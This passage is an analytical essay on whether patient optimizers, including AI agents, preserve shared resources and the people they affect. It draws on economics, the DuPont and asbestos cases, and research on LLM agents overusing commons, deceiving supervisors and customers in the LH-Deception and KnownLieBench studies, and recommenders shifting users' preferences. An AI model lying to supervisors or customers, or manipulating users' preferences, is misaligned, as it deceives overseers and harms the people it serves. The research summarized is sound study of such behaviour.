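There is a serious case that competition favors patient optimizers. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested that if people differ in patience, society will end up divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for a model in which households earn wages, save and cannot borrow against future wages. In the long-run steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else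 lives on wages alone.

Patient investors accumulate more wealth because they spend less of it. Suppose two investors begin with equal wealth and earn the same return. One has γ = 0.95 and spends 5 percent of its wealth each year, and the other has γ = 0.9 and spends 10 percent. The ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's grows by a factor of 0.95/0.9 each year. After 50 years the first owns about 15 times as much as the second, or 94 percent of the total.

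Lawrence Blume and David Easley made the argument much more general in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They assumed *complete markets*, where people can buy or sell a payment on any future date and in any circumstances, and an economy whose total output stays within fixed limits. Under these conditions, only discount factors and the accuracy of beliefs determine who keeps a share of consumption in the long run, regardless of how much people dislike risk. Among people with equally accurate beliefs, everyone except the most patient eventually disappears from the market.

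A patient investor with bad forecasts can still lose to a less patient one with better forecasts. Suppose both investors can bet each year on an event with an even chance of happening. The investor with γ = 0.95 believes the chance is 70 percent, and the one with γ = 0.9 correctly believes it is 50 percent. The patient investor's bad bets shrink its relative wealth by about 9 percent a year, while its higher saving adds only about 5 percent, so the impatient investor ends up with all the wealth. Because these markets reward accurate forecasts as well as patience, a capable and patient AI investor should do well in them.

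Complete markets can protect a stock even before patient people have accumulated much wealth. An impatient person who owns the lake outright can get more money now by selling it to somebody who will look after it than by emptying it, because the buyer would pay for all the future catches. The relevant discount rate is then the market's interest rate, which in Becker's steady state equals the most patient household's rate, about 5.3 percent if that household's γ is 0.95. If fish cost nothing to catch, this rate is low enough to save the fast-growing species but not the slow-growing one, which grows by at most 5 percent a year.

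The argument fails in many of the cases that matter here. Nobody can sell uncaught fish in the open sea, so a patient fisher cannot buy out the others, and any fish they leave behind go to rivals instead of adding to their own wealth. The café that needed 50 for its rent could not borrow against its regulars' trust, because there is no market for such loans. Blume and Easley show that their conclusions can fail when markets are incomplete, and that attitudes to risk can then affect who survives. Selection is also slow. In the example above, the patient investor takes 13 years to become twice as rich as the other, while five boats could empty their lake in a season.

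Even if patient owners end up with most firms, they still have to get whoever runs those firms to plan for the long term, and pressure to meet earnings forecasts can make that harder.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in a simulation that selection can also work against restraint. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for sharing a resource over 20 rounds. Half of the strategies came from prompts asking for selfish play and half from prompts asking for play in the group's interest. In each generation, 512 simulated users played in groups, and those who earned less tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more.

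In groups of 4, the users earned 91 percent of the most they could have earned together, and 56 percent of them used collective strategies. In groups of 64, they earned 15 percent, and only 19 percent used collective strategies. An assistant that harvests intensively in this game doubles its own catch for the round and spreads the damage over the whole group, so in a large group it nearly always outearns its neighbours. The users copied whoever was ahead, and because they shared the resource, an investor's restraint would have enriched everyone else. Some of the smaller groups consisted entirely of restrained assistants and did so well that others copied them.

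### AI agents that share a lake

The simulated fishery in *Cooperate or Collapse* resembles the five-boat example. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. The stock doubles each month up to that limit, and the fishery collapses if it falls below 5 tonnes. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean river water. The researchers ran each of 15 models five times in each version and counted a run as surviving if the resource lasted 12 months.

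GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53.3 percent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7 percent, GPT-4-turbo at 40 percent, the open model Qwen-110B at 20 percent and GPT-4 at 6.7 percent. The other models in the main comparison never lasted the year, and most collapsed in about a month. When a newcomer told to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, survival dropped to 33.3 percent.

These failures look more like poor foresight than impatience. When the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a stated amount, groups survived about four months longer on average. The sentence helped with the arithmetic but gave agents no new reason to care about later months. Conversation also helped, and agents that had sometimes succeeded overused the resource by 22 percent more without it. When asked to choose a catch on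 their own, even the best models picked a sustainable one at most 30 percent of the time.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery version with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived every run, as did DeepSeek-V3, which the original study had not tested. The smaller models collapsed within two months. GPT-4o-mini collapsed after one month, but survived all 12 months in every run when given the extra sentence.

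Some groups mixed models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived all three runs, because the DeepSeek agents persuaded the GPT-4o-mini agent to catch less after its first month. Groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents survived one run in three, and groups with three or more survived none. In another version with the same arithmetic, the agents had to remove trash from a shared house instead of harvesting fish, and nearly every model kept the house livable for the full year. A fixed discount factor cannot explain that difference, so a model's success with the fish is weak evidence of how patient it would be elsewhere.

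### Draining an energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) asked whether newer agents sustained a shared stock and whether they could have. Each run had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. Each agent managed a household that produced spare electricity by day, needed more than that surplus at night, and could draw the difference from a shared reserve. The reserve regrew like a fish stock, fastest when half full. In the main comparison, the researchers changed only its regrowth.

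The four households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply running for as long as the run lasted, and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everybody. It did not ask the agents to cooperate, and they could not communicate with each other. Each of the 180 runs lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know that, so they could not plan for the last round.

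When the reserve could regrow by 11 kilowatt-hours or more a round, nearly all groups kept it at or above half of its capacity. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, 29 of the 30 groups working at low reasoning effort emptied it, on average between rounds 14 and 20. The same agents that overdrew the reserve later had to buy electricity from the grid, and they bought more than 90 percent of it in the second half of the run.

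The households could have avoided this by switching off some of their demand, which cost them half as much per unit as running short. The researchers calculated that a planner acting for all four households with γ = 0.95 would never let the reserve fall below half. They then calculated what the four households would do if each cared only about its own supply. These households also preserved the reserve at γ = 0.95, but ran it down at γ = 0.9.

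The real agents depleted the reserve in a pattern closest to the one calculated for selfish households with a discount factor (γ) between 0.9 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not treat this range as the models' own discount factor, because a poor understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. Their calculations also considered only plans with fixed proportions, such as always requesting the same fraction of what a household needs. The study has no runs in which a single agent controls the whole reserve, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from rivalry and how much from errors like those of the models that mismanaged a potato field alone.

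### Kings and reasoners

Borah (2026) found in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* that giving one agent control does not guarantee care for a shared resource. In the experiment, four agents drew on a pool of 120 dollars for up to 12 rounds. The pool doubled each round up to its original size, and each agent also earned a quarter of whatever the group left. When the four agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison survived all 12 rounds in each of five runs, while o4-mini did so in 40 percent of runs. In another version, one agent was king and could take everything left after the other three had drawn their share.

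Such a king is close to Olson's stationary bandit, with secure tenure and a known end date. Suppose the others take 15 dollars each from a full pool. Taking the remaining 75 pays the king 25 once and ends the game. Taking 15 pays it 20 and lets the pool recover, so it can earn 20 again next round. Here G is 5 and L is 20, so the king should hold back until the last round if γ is above 0.2.

GPT-4o's groups survived in every run, and its kings took little early and a large share only at the end, as a patient optimizer would. Groups of o3 survived in 40 percent of runs, and groups of GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini never survived. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96 percent of what was left and emptied the pool almost immediately. Borah also asked the six models whether immediate maximum extraction or a sustainable strategy earned more over several rounds. Each answered correctly at least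 92 percent of the time, so most of them could identify the better strategy but did not follow it.

More reasoning before choosing has helped some models but not others. In the energy study, high reasoning effort cut the average amount by which Gemini's reserve fell below half capacity from 46 to 10 percent, but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok. What agents reason about may matter more than how long they reason. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in the environment from *Cooperate or Collapse* without letting them talk. Agents that worked out a division of labor from the shared situation had a total gain of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another.

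Some results that seem to show reasoning making agents worse come from games that reward selfishness. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a common pot, which grew by 60 percent before the members split it evenly. Older models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini models between 5.4 and 12.6. If all seven share one pot, each contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, and no stock carries over to the next round. Unless other agents reward contributing or punish keeping, even perfectly patient agents would gain by keeping their tokens.

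In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five agents write, vote on and enforce their own fishing laws, testing eight models with five runs of each. Every agent needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if it could not cover a shortage from its savings. When fish were plentiful, 52.5 percent of groups without laws lasted 12 rounds with no agent starving, compared with 75 percent of groups with laws. The difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

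In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. One of 40 groups succeeded with laws alone, and 11 of 40 succeeded when the agents also used extended reasoning. All 11 did so by removing members.

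## Attributes that never pay back

The fishing boats and households that emptied their shared stocks lost income or power themselves. But the café's noisy kitchen fan harms only the neighbours, so L is zero and patience doesn't help. Economists call a harm to someone other than whoever caused it an *externality*. Better foresight doesn't help either, because even if the manager could predict the neighbours' sleep for the next thirty years, nothing in the forecast would change its profit.

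### DuPont's neighbours

For six decades DuPont released PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, into the air, ground and water around its plant in West Virginia. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents from later lawsuits to work out whether this was profitable. They focused on 1984, when DuPont's scientists already knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. That year employees quietly collected tap water near the plant and found PFOA in it.

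In May, executives met to decide whether to give up PFOA, install an incinerator to reduce the pollution, or carry on as before. They carried on and later more than doubled production. The table gives the amounts at stake, discounted to 1984.

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from using PFOA | about 1,100 |
| Harm to neighbours' health | at least 369 |
| Legal penalties DuPont eventually paid | about 100 |
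| Cost of the incinerator | 18.8 |

The harm figure is deliberately low because it covers only 70,000 people in six water districts and six diseases, and leaves out damage to the environment. The penalties added up to more than 1.1 billion dollars, not adjusted for inflation, but nearly all of that came due in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales discounted the penalties at 9.8 percent a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984.

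The incinerator was well worth its cost to society as a whole, but it was worth buying for DuPont only if the chance of paying the penalties was above about 19 percent. Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have put the chance lower. Chemical companies rarely reported risks at the time. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered a partial amnesty in 1991, they sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. DuPont was also unlucky. A farming family whose cattle had died hired Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and he found one passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of documents. But almost any chain of events looks unlikely in hindsight, and nobody knows what odds the executives assumed.

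A more patient company would have given the penalties more weight. If the incinerator had run only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, the break-even chance of being caught would be about 16 percent at the 1984 interest rate and about 8 percent with no discounting beyond expected inflation. Even at the lower threshold, a company that thought it had a 5 percent chance of being caught would have done without the incinerator.

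This mostly supports Roe's *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022), which argues that people often blame short horizons for harm that firms cause because other people bear it. Roe points out that someone who held DuPont's shares for all sixty years made money from the pollution. He concedes that penalties come later than profits, but treats the delay as secondary. On the 1984 figures, the delay mattered somewhat more than he allows, since it determined the choice for any company that put the chance between 8 and 16 percent.

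DuPont took more care with its workers than with its neighbours. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported that PFOA had caused eye and nostril defects in unborn rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with the chemical, and two had defects of the same kind. The company moved its female workers out of the unit, but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours, whose drinking water contained PFOA. The 1984 memo assured executives that workers' exposure was below the company's limit, but did not discuss a safe level for the community.

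The company, the chemical and the discount rate were the same for workers and neighbours. A worker who fell ill would soon have cost DuPont money and was likely to suspect the cause, whereas most neighbours had never heard of PFOA. The difference in treatment fits the profit calculation, though managers may also have cared more about people they knew. Conscience played some part at DuPont. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments preferred to stop using PFOA altogether, but overruled them.

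### Diseases that take forty years

Asbestos harmed its producers' own workers, whom a patient employer has some reason to protect, but the harm came late. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, usually appears 20 to 50 years after somebody breathes in the fibres. Johns-Manville was the largest asbestos producer in the United States. In 1949 its doctor, Kenneth Smith, advised against telling workers that their X-rays showed early lung damage, so that they could keep working and the company could benefit from their experience. A skilled worker with damaged lungs may have many productive years left, and the worst of the illness often comes after retirement.

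The costs eventually reached Johns-Manville. In August 1982, facing about 16,500 lawsuits and expecting many more, it filed for bankruptcy. Its shareholders lost most of their stake. A trust, funded largely with the company's stock and future profits, took over the claims in 1988 and soon ran short of money. From 1995 it paid claimants 10 percent of the value of their claims, and later about 5 percent, so the sick and their families bore most of the loss. The company went on making insulation, and Berkshire Hathaway bought it in 2001.

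A manager in 1947 who foresaw all this and used a discount rate of 8 percent would have counted each dollar lost in 1982 as about 7 cents. Such harm counts for even less because a firm's liability fades over time. According to Roe, the firm may close or merge before anyone sues, the cause becomes harder to prove, and the legal deadline for suing may pass. Roe illustrates the problem of proving cause with a mesothelioma patient who also smoked. Lung cancer would be a better example, because asbestos and smoking both cause it, while smoking doesn't cause mesothelioma.

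Suppose a firm will owe 100 for a disease that appears in 40 years, and each year there is a 3 percent chance that the claim lapses for one of these reasons. The firm values the debt at about 9 if its discount rate is 3 percent, and at about 30 if it doesn't discount at all. The other 70 is the victim's expected loss, which the firm leaves out of its calculation however patient it becomes.

### Retired workers

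A café's profit doesn't depend on the health of its retired cooks, and paying their pensions doesn't directly add to profit either. Unless the law protects those pensions, only the reaction of people who still affect profit keeps a profit-maximizing employer from cancelling them. Current staff who see a former colleague lose a pension will expect the same treatment and ask for higher wages now.

Suppose a firm pays each of ten retired workers 30 a year, and each current worker would demand 20 a year more if the firm stopped. With twenty current workers, stopping would save 300 and cost 400, so the firm keeps paying. With ten, stopping would cost only 200, so the firm stops. Retired workers are therefore most at risk in a shrinking firm, which has many of them and few current workers to demand higher pay in response. *The Win-Win That Wasn't*, by Kovvali and Strine, lists workers with failed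 pension plans among those who bear the losses after shareholders have taken their profits. A one-time customer, such as the café's tourist, is in a similar position but may lack even the indirect protection that current workers give retired ones.

### Farm animals and McInerney's curve

A farm animal can't sue, quit, vote or warn other animals, so its welfare affects the farmer's profit only through what it produces. The agricultural economist John McInerney drew a curve with output on the horizontal axis and the animal's welfare on the vertical axis.

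The curve starts with an animal that gets little human care. Feed, shelter and treatment for disease raise its output and its welfare together until welfare peaks. Past the peak, the farmer can still increase output by breeding for faster growth or keeping animals closer together, but welfare falls, slowly at first and then steeply. Eventually the animal's body fails and output collapses too. A farmer seeking profit has reason to avoid the collapse but not to stop at the peak, because the lost welfare doesn't appear in the farm's accounts.

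Space for laying hens works the same way. Crowded hens lay less and die sooner, so suppose a hen with *a* square centimetres of space earns 13 − 900,000/*a*² dollars a year after feed and the other costs of keeping her. The formula's numbers are invented, but the last two rows use the European Union's legal minimum space for caged hens and, roughly, its minimum for cage-free hens.

| Space per hen, cm² | Profit per hen, dollars | Profit per square metre of shed, dollars |
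|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.00 | 100 |
| 456 | 8.67 | 190 |
| 750 | 11.40 | 152 |
| 1,111 | 12.27 | 110 |

Each hen earns more with more space, but the shed's total profit peaks at about 456 square centimetres per hen, less than a sheet of A4 paper. A farmer who gives the hens either less or more space than that makes less money.

Researchers have measured both how much breeding has increased the growth of chickens raised for meat and how many of these birds have trouble walking. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised three kinds of chicken on the same feed: two lines that breeders had stopped selecting for growth in 1957 and 1978, and a commercial bird from 2005. At 56 days they weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) scored how well 51,000 birds from 176 British flocks could walk at an average age of 40 days, after farmers had already killed many of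 the worst-affected birds. Of the birds scored, 27.6 percent walked poorly and 3.3 percent could hardly walk, and the main risk factors were those linked to fast growth.

A chicken that can't reach its feed stops growing, so producers have a reason to prevent the most severe lameness, but a bird that limps to the feeder and reaches its target weight still sells. A long planning horizon makes almost no difference to producers, because the bird lives for about six weeks, and a discount rate of 10 percent a year reduces a payoff by only about 1 percent in that time. Breeding companies plan decades ahead and may well select against lameness, but only as far as their customers' profits justify it.

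### Whether long-run value takes care of everybody

Corporate lawyers and economists have argued about the same question for decades with regard to human managers. The best-known defence of a single goal is the economist Michael Jensen's *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). Jensen argues that nobody can maximize in more than one dimension, so a firm needs one objective. Under his proposal, which he calls *enlightened value maximization* in the 2002 version of the article, managers should pay attention to all the firm's *stakeholders* (workers, customers, neighbours and anyone else it affects) and settle conflicts between them by asking what adds most to the firm's long-run value.

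Google's decision to show fewer mobile ads supports Jensen, because the company was protecting its later revenue and reported that users gained too. In the case of DuPont's incinerator, however, managers who followed his rule and thought they had a one in ten chance of being caught would have refused to spend 18.8 million dollars to prevent at least 369 million dollars of harm.

Jensen could fairly answer that his claim does not cover DuPont's pollution. He says that firms that maximize their value also maximize social welfare "in the absence of externalities and monopoly", and the pollution was an externality. But this means that his argument leaves out the attributes with L = 0. Economists disagree about how large an omission this is. In a 2022 survey cited by Shapira and Zingales, 47 percent of the leading financial economists asked said that profit maximization does not create significant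 negative externalities, and 30 percent said that it does.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made the opposing case in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). If treating stakeholders well raises long-run value, a manager who cares only about shareholders will do it anyway. If it lowers long-run value, Jensen's rule forbids it. Telling managers to consider stakeholders as a means to long-run value therefore changes no decision in which stakeholders' interests conflict with that value. Kovvali and Macey's *Private Profits and Public Business* cites Bebchuk and Tallarita for the view that public policy serves stakeholders better than changes in corporate governance.

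The DuPont case supports their argument, but the argument is weaker where managers don't know what is profitable. The employers in the munitions factories didn't know that very long weeks were losing them money, and an instruction to look into their workers' health might have led them to find out. Such an instruction would not have helped DuPont's neighbours, because the company's executives had information about the harm and chose not to study it further.

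A stronger version of Jensen's view has also influenced American law. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that shareholders are paid last, after workers, lenders and suppliers have received what they are owed, so shareholders can gain only if the firm creates something of value. If a company profits by moving a factory, they reasoned, the new town must gain more than the old one loses. Kovvali and Strine reply that the move may be profitable only because workers in the new town have less bargaining power. They cite Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, who estimate that about 44 percent of the rise in the value of American shares between 1989 and 2017 came from a shift of income toward shareholders, mostly from workers, and only 25 percent from economic growth. The shift raised share values without adding anything for society, and it lasted for decades, so it is hard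 to blame on short horizons. But the estimate doesn't by itself show that firms' pursuit of profit caused the shift.

Roe also considers whether very broad ownership could make up for what single firms ignore. An index fund owns a slice of every large listed company, so a firm that pollutes may hurt other firms in the same fund. Suppose pollution saves one firm 10 and does 30 of harm, 8 to other listed companies and 22 to people's health. A fund that owns a fifth of every listed company gains 2 and loses 1.6, so it prefers the pollution. A fund that owned all of them would gain 10 and lose 8 and make the same choice. Either fund would oppose the pollution only if it also counted harm to people who own nothing in it.

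### Turning zero into a cost

Defenders of profit maximization usually reply that society can make harm expensive. Courts award damages, regulators impose fines, and angry customers and employees leave. Suppose the town council charges the café 10 a year for as long as its fan keeps the neighbours awake, and a quieter fan costs 50. L is now 10, and the manager buys the quieter fan if γ is at least 50/60, or about 0.833. The earlier results about patience now apply to the neighbours' sleep as they do to the regulars' trust.

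The earlier results about detection also apply here. If the inspector catches the noise in only half of the years, the expected charge is 5 and the threshold rises to about 0.909. Roe gives an extreme example in which a thousand firms each gain 1 million dollars at outsiders' expense, and one of them gets caught and pays 50 million. Each firm faced an expected cost of only 50,000 dollars, so the decision was profitable at any horizon, even though the firm that paid looks as if it sacrificed its future for a quick profit.

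The courts, regulators and the company's reputation all failed to deter DuPont's pollution. Shapira and Zingales find that the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 exempted chemicals already in use, including PFOA, and relied on companies to report what they knew about their products. This gave a company with a very profitable chemical a reason to stop studying it. Reputation didn't work because news of the pollution emerged only in the 2000s. By then the executives of the 1980s had died, retired or otherwise escaped attention, and the press did not mention them. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputational damage deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, scattered and probabilistic.

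Courts can correct for delay by adding interest from the date of the harm, and Shapira and Zingales propose better rules for doing so. Had DuPont expected to owe the full 369 million dollars with interest at 9.8 percent, the bill in 2017 would have been about 8 billion dollars. Its value in 1984 would have been 369 million however long the lawsuits took, so the incinerator would have been worth buying if the chance of detection was above about 5 percent. But an 8-billion-dollar bill could bankrupt many companies, as asbestos did Johns-Manville, and a company gains nothing from avoiding a penalty it could never pay. Shapira and Zingales also warn that harsher penalties may give companies more reason to hide evidence. To raise the chance of detection instead of the size of the penalty, they would add a *qui tam* rule, which lets private people, including a company's own employees, sue on the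 government's behalf and keep part of the money.

The threat also has to be believable. Kovvali and Macey describe industries, such as electricity, defence and banking, in which the government can't let a firm fail and so can't punish it severely. The firm may even pass the cost of breaking the rules on to its customers. Suppose a power company saves 10 by skipping maintenance and faces a 50 percent chance of a fine of 100. The expected fine is 50, which is more than the company saves. But if the regulator lets it recover 90 percent of the fine through higher bills, the expected cost falls to 5 and skipping maintenance pays.

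An immediate tax avoids several of these problems. Roe prefers a carbon tax to longer corporate horizons as a remedy for climate change, and notes that oil companies already plan decades ahead. If firms pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide when they emit it, even an impatient firm has a reason to emit less, and nobody has to prove decades later whose emissions caused which flood. But such a tax works only for things that somebody can measure, which excludes many of the attributes that proxies leave out.

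Animals' protection depends entirely on people who care about them. The European Union banned the smallest and barest hen cages from 2012, and a farmer who sells eggs there has to comply whatever their discount rate. In the invented example, moving from 456 to 750 square centimetres per hen costs the farmer 38 dollars a year for each square metre of shed, about a fifth of the profit. The farmer could gain that much by cheating on the rule, moving production to a country without one, or persuading legislators to repeal it. Companies can also help shape a law as it is written, as DuPont did with the 1976 law that exempted PFOA.

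## Farsighted optimizers that manipulate or replace instead of preserving

Farsighted optimizers can often spend money once to remove a recurring cost. A farmer who pays to persuade legislators to repeal a rule on hen cages, for example, never has to comply with it again. The argument for preservation assumes that a patient manager looks after the cook because a worn-out cook would cost it money every year, but the manager could also spend money so that it no longer needs a cook.

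### Paying once to make neglect free

Suppose proper breaks and shorter shifts for the head cook cost the café u = 10 a year, in hundreds of dollars, starting now. Without them the cook wears out, and the café loses L = 20 in every later year. The café could also buy a cooking machine for I = 100 that lasts forever and costs as much to run as the cook's wages. A newly hired cook would need the same care, but the machine would need no upkeep.

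Counted from today, neglect costs γL/(1 − γ), upkeep costs u/(1 − γ) and the machine costs I.

| γ | Neglect | Upkeep | Machine | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13 | 17 | 100 | neglect |
| 0.8 | 80 | 50 | 100 | upkeep |
| 0.95 | 380 | 200 | 100 | machine |

Upkeep beats neglect if the discount factor γ is at least u/L, or 0.5. The machine beats upkeep if I < u/(1 − γ), which here means a γ above 0.9. The manager therefore looks after the cook only if γ is between 0.5 and 0.9. As γ approaches 1, the total discounted cost of upkeep grows without limit, so a patient enough manager will buy the machine whatever its one-time price.

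As capability grows, better engineering makes the machine cheaper, which lowers the upper end of the range of discount factors at which the manager looks after the cook. At a price of 40, a manager with γ = 0.8 buys the machine. Below 20, looking after the cook is not worthwhile at any discount factor.

All this depends on the machine lasting longer than the care it replaces. A machine that cost 100 and wore out every ten years would average 10 a year, the same as the cook's upkeep, but the café would pay earlier, so upkeep would be cheaper at any γ below 1. If the machine needs maintenance of v a year, the condition becomes I < (u − v)/(1 − γ), so a machine that costs as much to maintain as the cook is never worth buying, however patient the café is.

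Automation can be good for people, for instance when the job is dangerous. Replacing the cook protects the cook's back but leaves the cook out of work, and neither effect shows up in the café's profit. Locking customers in is harder to defend. Suppose fresh ingredients cost the café 10 a year more than stale ones, and the manager could buy the only other café in the district for 100 and close it, leaving customers with nowhere else to go. A manager with γ above 0.9 would buy the rival and switch to stale food, while a less patient one might keep earning customers' trust.

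Farsighted optimizers can manipulate rules too. When the town council charged the café 10 a year for its noisy fan, a manager with γ of at least 0.833 bought a quieter one for 50. If lobbying the council to drop the charge costs 40 and is sure to work, a manager with γ of at least 0.8 lobbies and a less patient one pays the charge, so no manager buys the quieter fan.

### Being believed and being honest

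Trust is what customers believe about a seller, and trustworthiness is whether the seller deserves that trust. Profit depends on trust, so a café that cheats and never gets caught earns as much from its regulars as an honest one, and it also keeps the money it saved on food.

An optimizer can therefore invest in not getting caught. A manager that could save G = 50 on ingredients every year, with a 25 percent chance each year of losing its regulars, stayed honest at γ = 0.95 because honesty was worth 400 and cheating 243. Suppose strong spices and charming replies to complaints cut the chance of discovery to 5 percent. Cheating is then worth about 718, so the manager would pay up to 318 for them. A manager with γ = 0.85, which would have cheated anyway, would pay at most about 170. At the 5 percent risk, a manager stays honest only if γ is above about 0.98.

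*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a long working relationship to see how deception affects trust. One language model, the performer, works through 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup. Another, the supervisor, judges each attempt, gives feedback and updates a trust score between −1 and 1. Random events add pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless they get a report within two weeks. After each run, GPT-5 reads the whole record and marks the deceptive replies.

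The researchers ran 11 models 20 times each. The share of deceptive replies ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, and most of the deception consisted of invented information. Models that deceived more generally earned less trust, as the preservation argument requires, but some did much better than their honesty would suggest:

| Model | Deceptive replies | Supervisor's trust | Satisfaction with the work |
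|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.75 | −0.18 |

OpenAI's o3 deceived about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4 but earned more trust, although the gap in trust is only about twice its standard error. Across all 11 models, the rankings by trust and by satisfaction with the work are almost the same. One explanation is that the supervisor, which couldn't catch every lie, took good work as a sign of honesty. Another is that the supervisor gave both scores in the same reply, so they would tend to move together whatever the performer did.

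The deception figures are also uncertain. A human expert checked GPT-5's verdicts on one run and disagreed with one of 16. Models that needed more attempts per task were marked as deceptive more often, so some of these marks may reflect weak models struggling with the work. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests newer models with a benchmark called KnownLieBench. A model acts as a customer service agent for a simulated customer in one of eight areas, such as airline refunds or rental deposits. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model what the customer is entitled to, and they count lies only where it answered correctly, which rules out most honest mistakes. The agent then receives a private business reason to deny the customer's claim, but no instruction to lie.

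The customer begins with high, medium or low trust, which changes after every case and carries over to the next. A trusting customer is less likely to look up the rules. Trust is measured from 0 to 1, and a customer at 0.85 loses about 0.48 if it catches a lie. An undetected lie raises trust by 0.01, nearly as much as an uneventful honest conversation does. Telling the customer about a benefit it is owed raises trust by about 0.03.

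Across 18 models, agents with a business reason to lie did so in about a quarter of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases. Without the business reason, the models with reported results made false claims in at most 2.1 percent of cases.

The starting level of trust made almost no difference to how often the agents lied, but it greatly affected whether the lies worked. Among the 11 models that lied most, customers caught 72 percent of the lies at low trust and 32 percent at high trust, while the share that succeeded rose from 18 to 58 percent. A calculating optimizer would have lied more often to the customers who were easier to fool, but these agents didn't, perhaps because they could judge a customer's trust only from its replies. So there is little sign in this test that they were managing trust as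 an asset.

Training may change that. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on its own conversations. Selecting for honesty reduced its lying. Selecting for deception did not make it lie more often when it had a business reason to lie, but its lies succeeded more often in conversations where it had no such reason. An owner who checked only how often the agent lied would miss that its lies had become more successful.

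### Changing what users want

A service that recommends news or videos can also raise its score by changing its users. If it is scored on how often it correctly predicts what people will click, it can improve its predictions or make people easier to predict, for example by encouraging a taste for one kind of story or driving away everybody with unusual tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon *auto-induced distributional shift*, which is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For a recommender, those inputs are its users.

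Their simplest experiment is a small version of the café's choice. At every step an agent can defect or cooperate, and cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 but raises its next reward by 1. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Agents that had cooperated in earlier steps had higher scores, so the loop copied them, and large groups often learned to cooperate. The loop made the agents act with foresight even though γ was still 0.

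The researchers then simulated a news service in which seeing a story on a topic always increases a user's interest in that topic, and users who dislike the stories visit less. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that this kind of training can increase it.

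*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders with different horizons, again with simulated users. A recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement pushed nearly everyone's preferences toward the same point, and a shortsighted one did this to a lesser extent. To judge whether a shift was unwanted, the researchers estimated how preferences would have changed under random recommendations and measured how far each recommender departed from that. The long-run recommender scored 35 percent worse on this measure than the shortsighted one, which scored 40 percent worse than a recommender trained to avoid such departures.

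Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this kind of behavior *user tampering*. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, they simulated a service that recommends political content. The algorithm learned to polarize users with its early recommendations, because polarized users then clicked more reliably on content that matched their new views. Like the cooking machine, this is a one-time investment, but it changes the customer. The optimizer gains from this only if it counts the later clicks.

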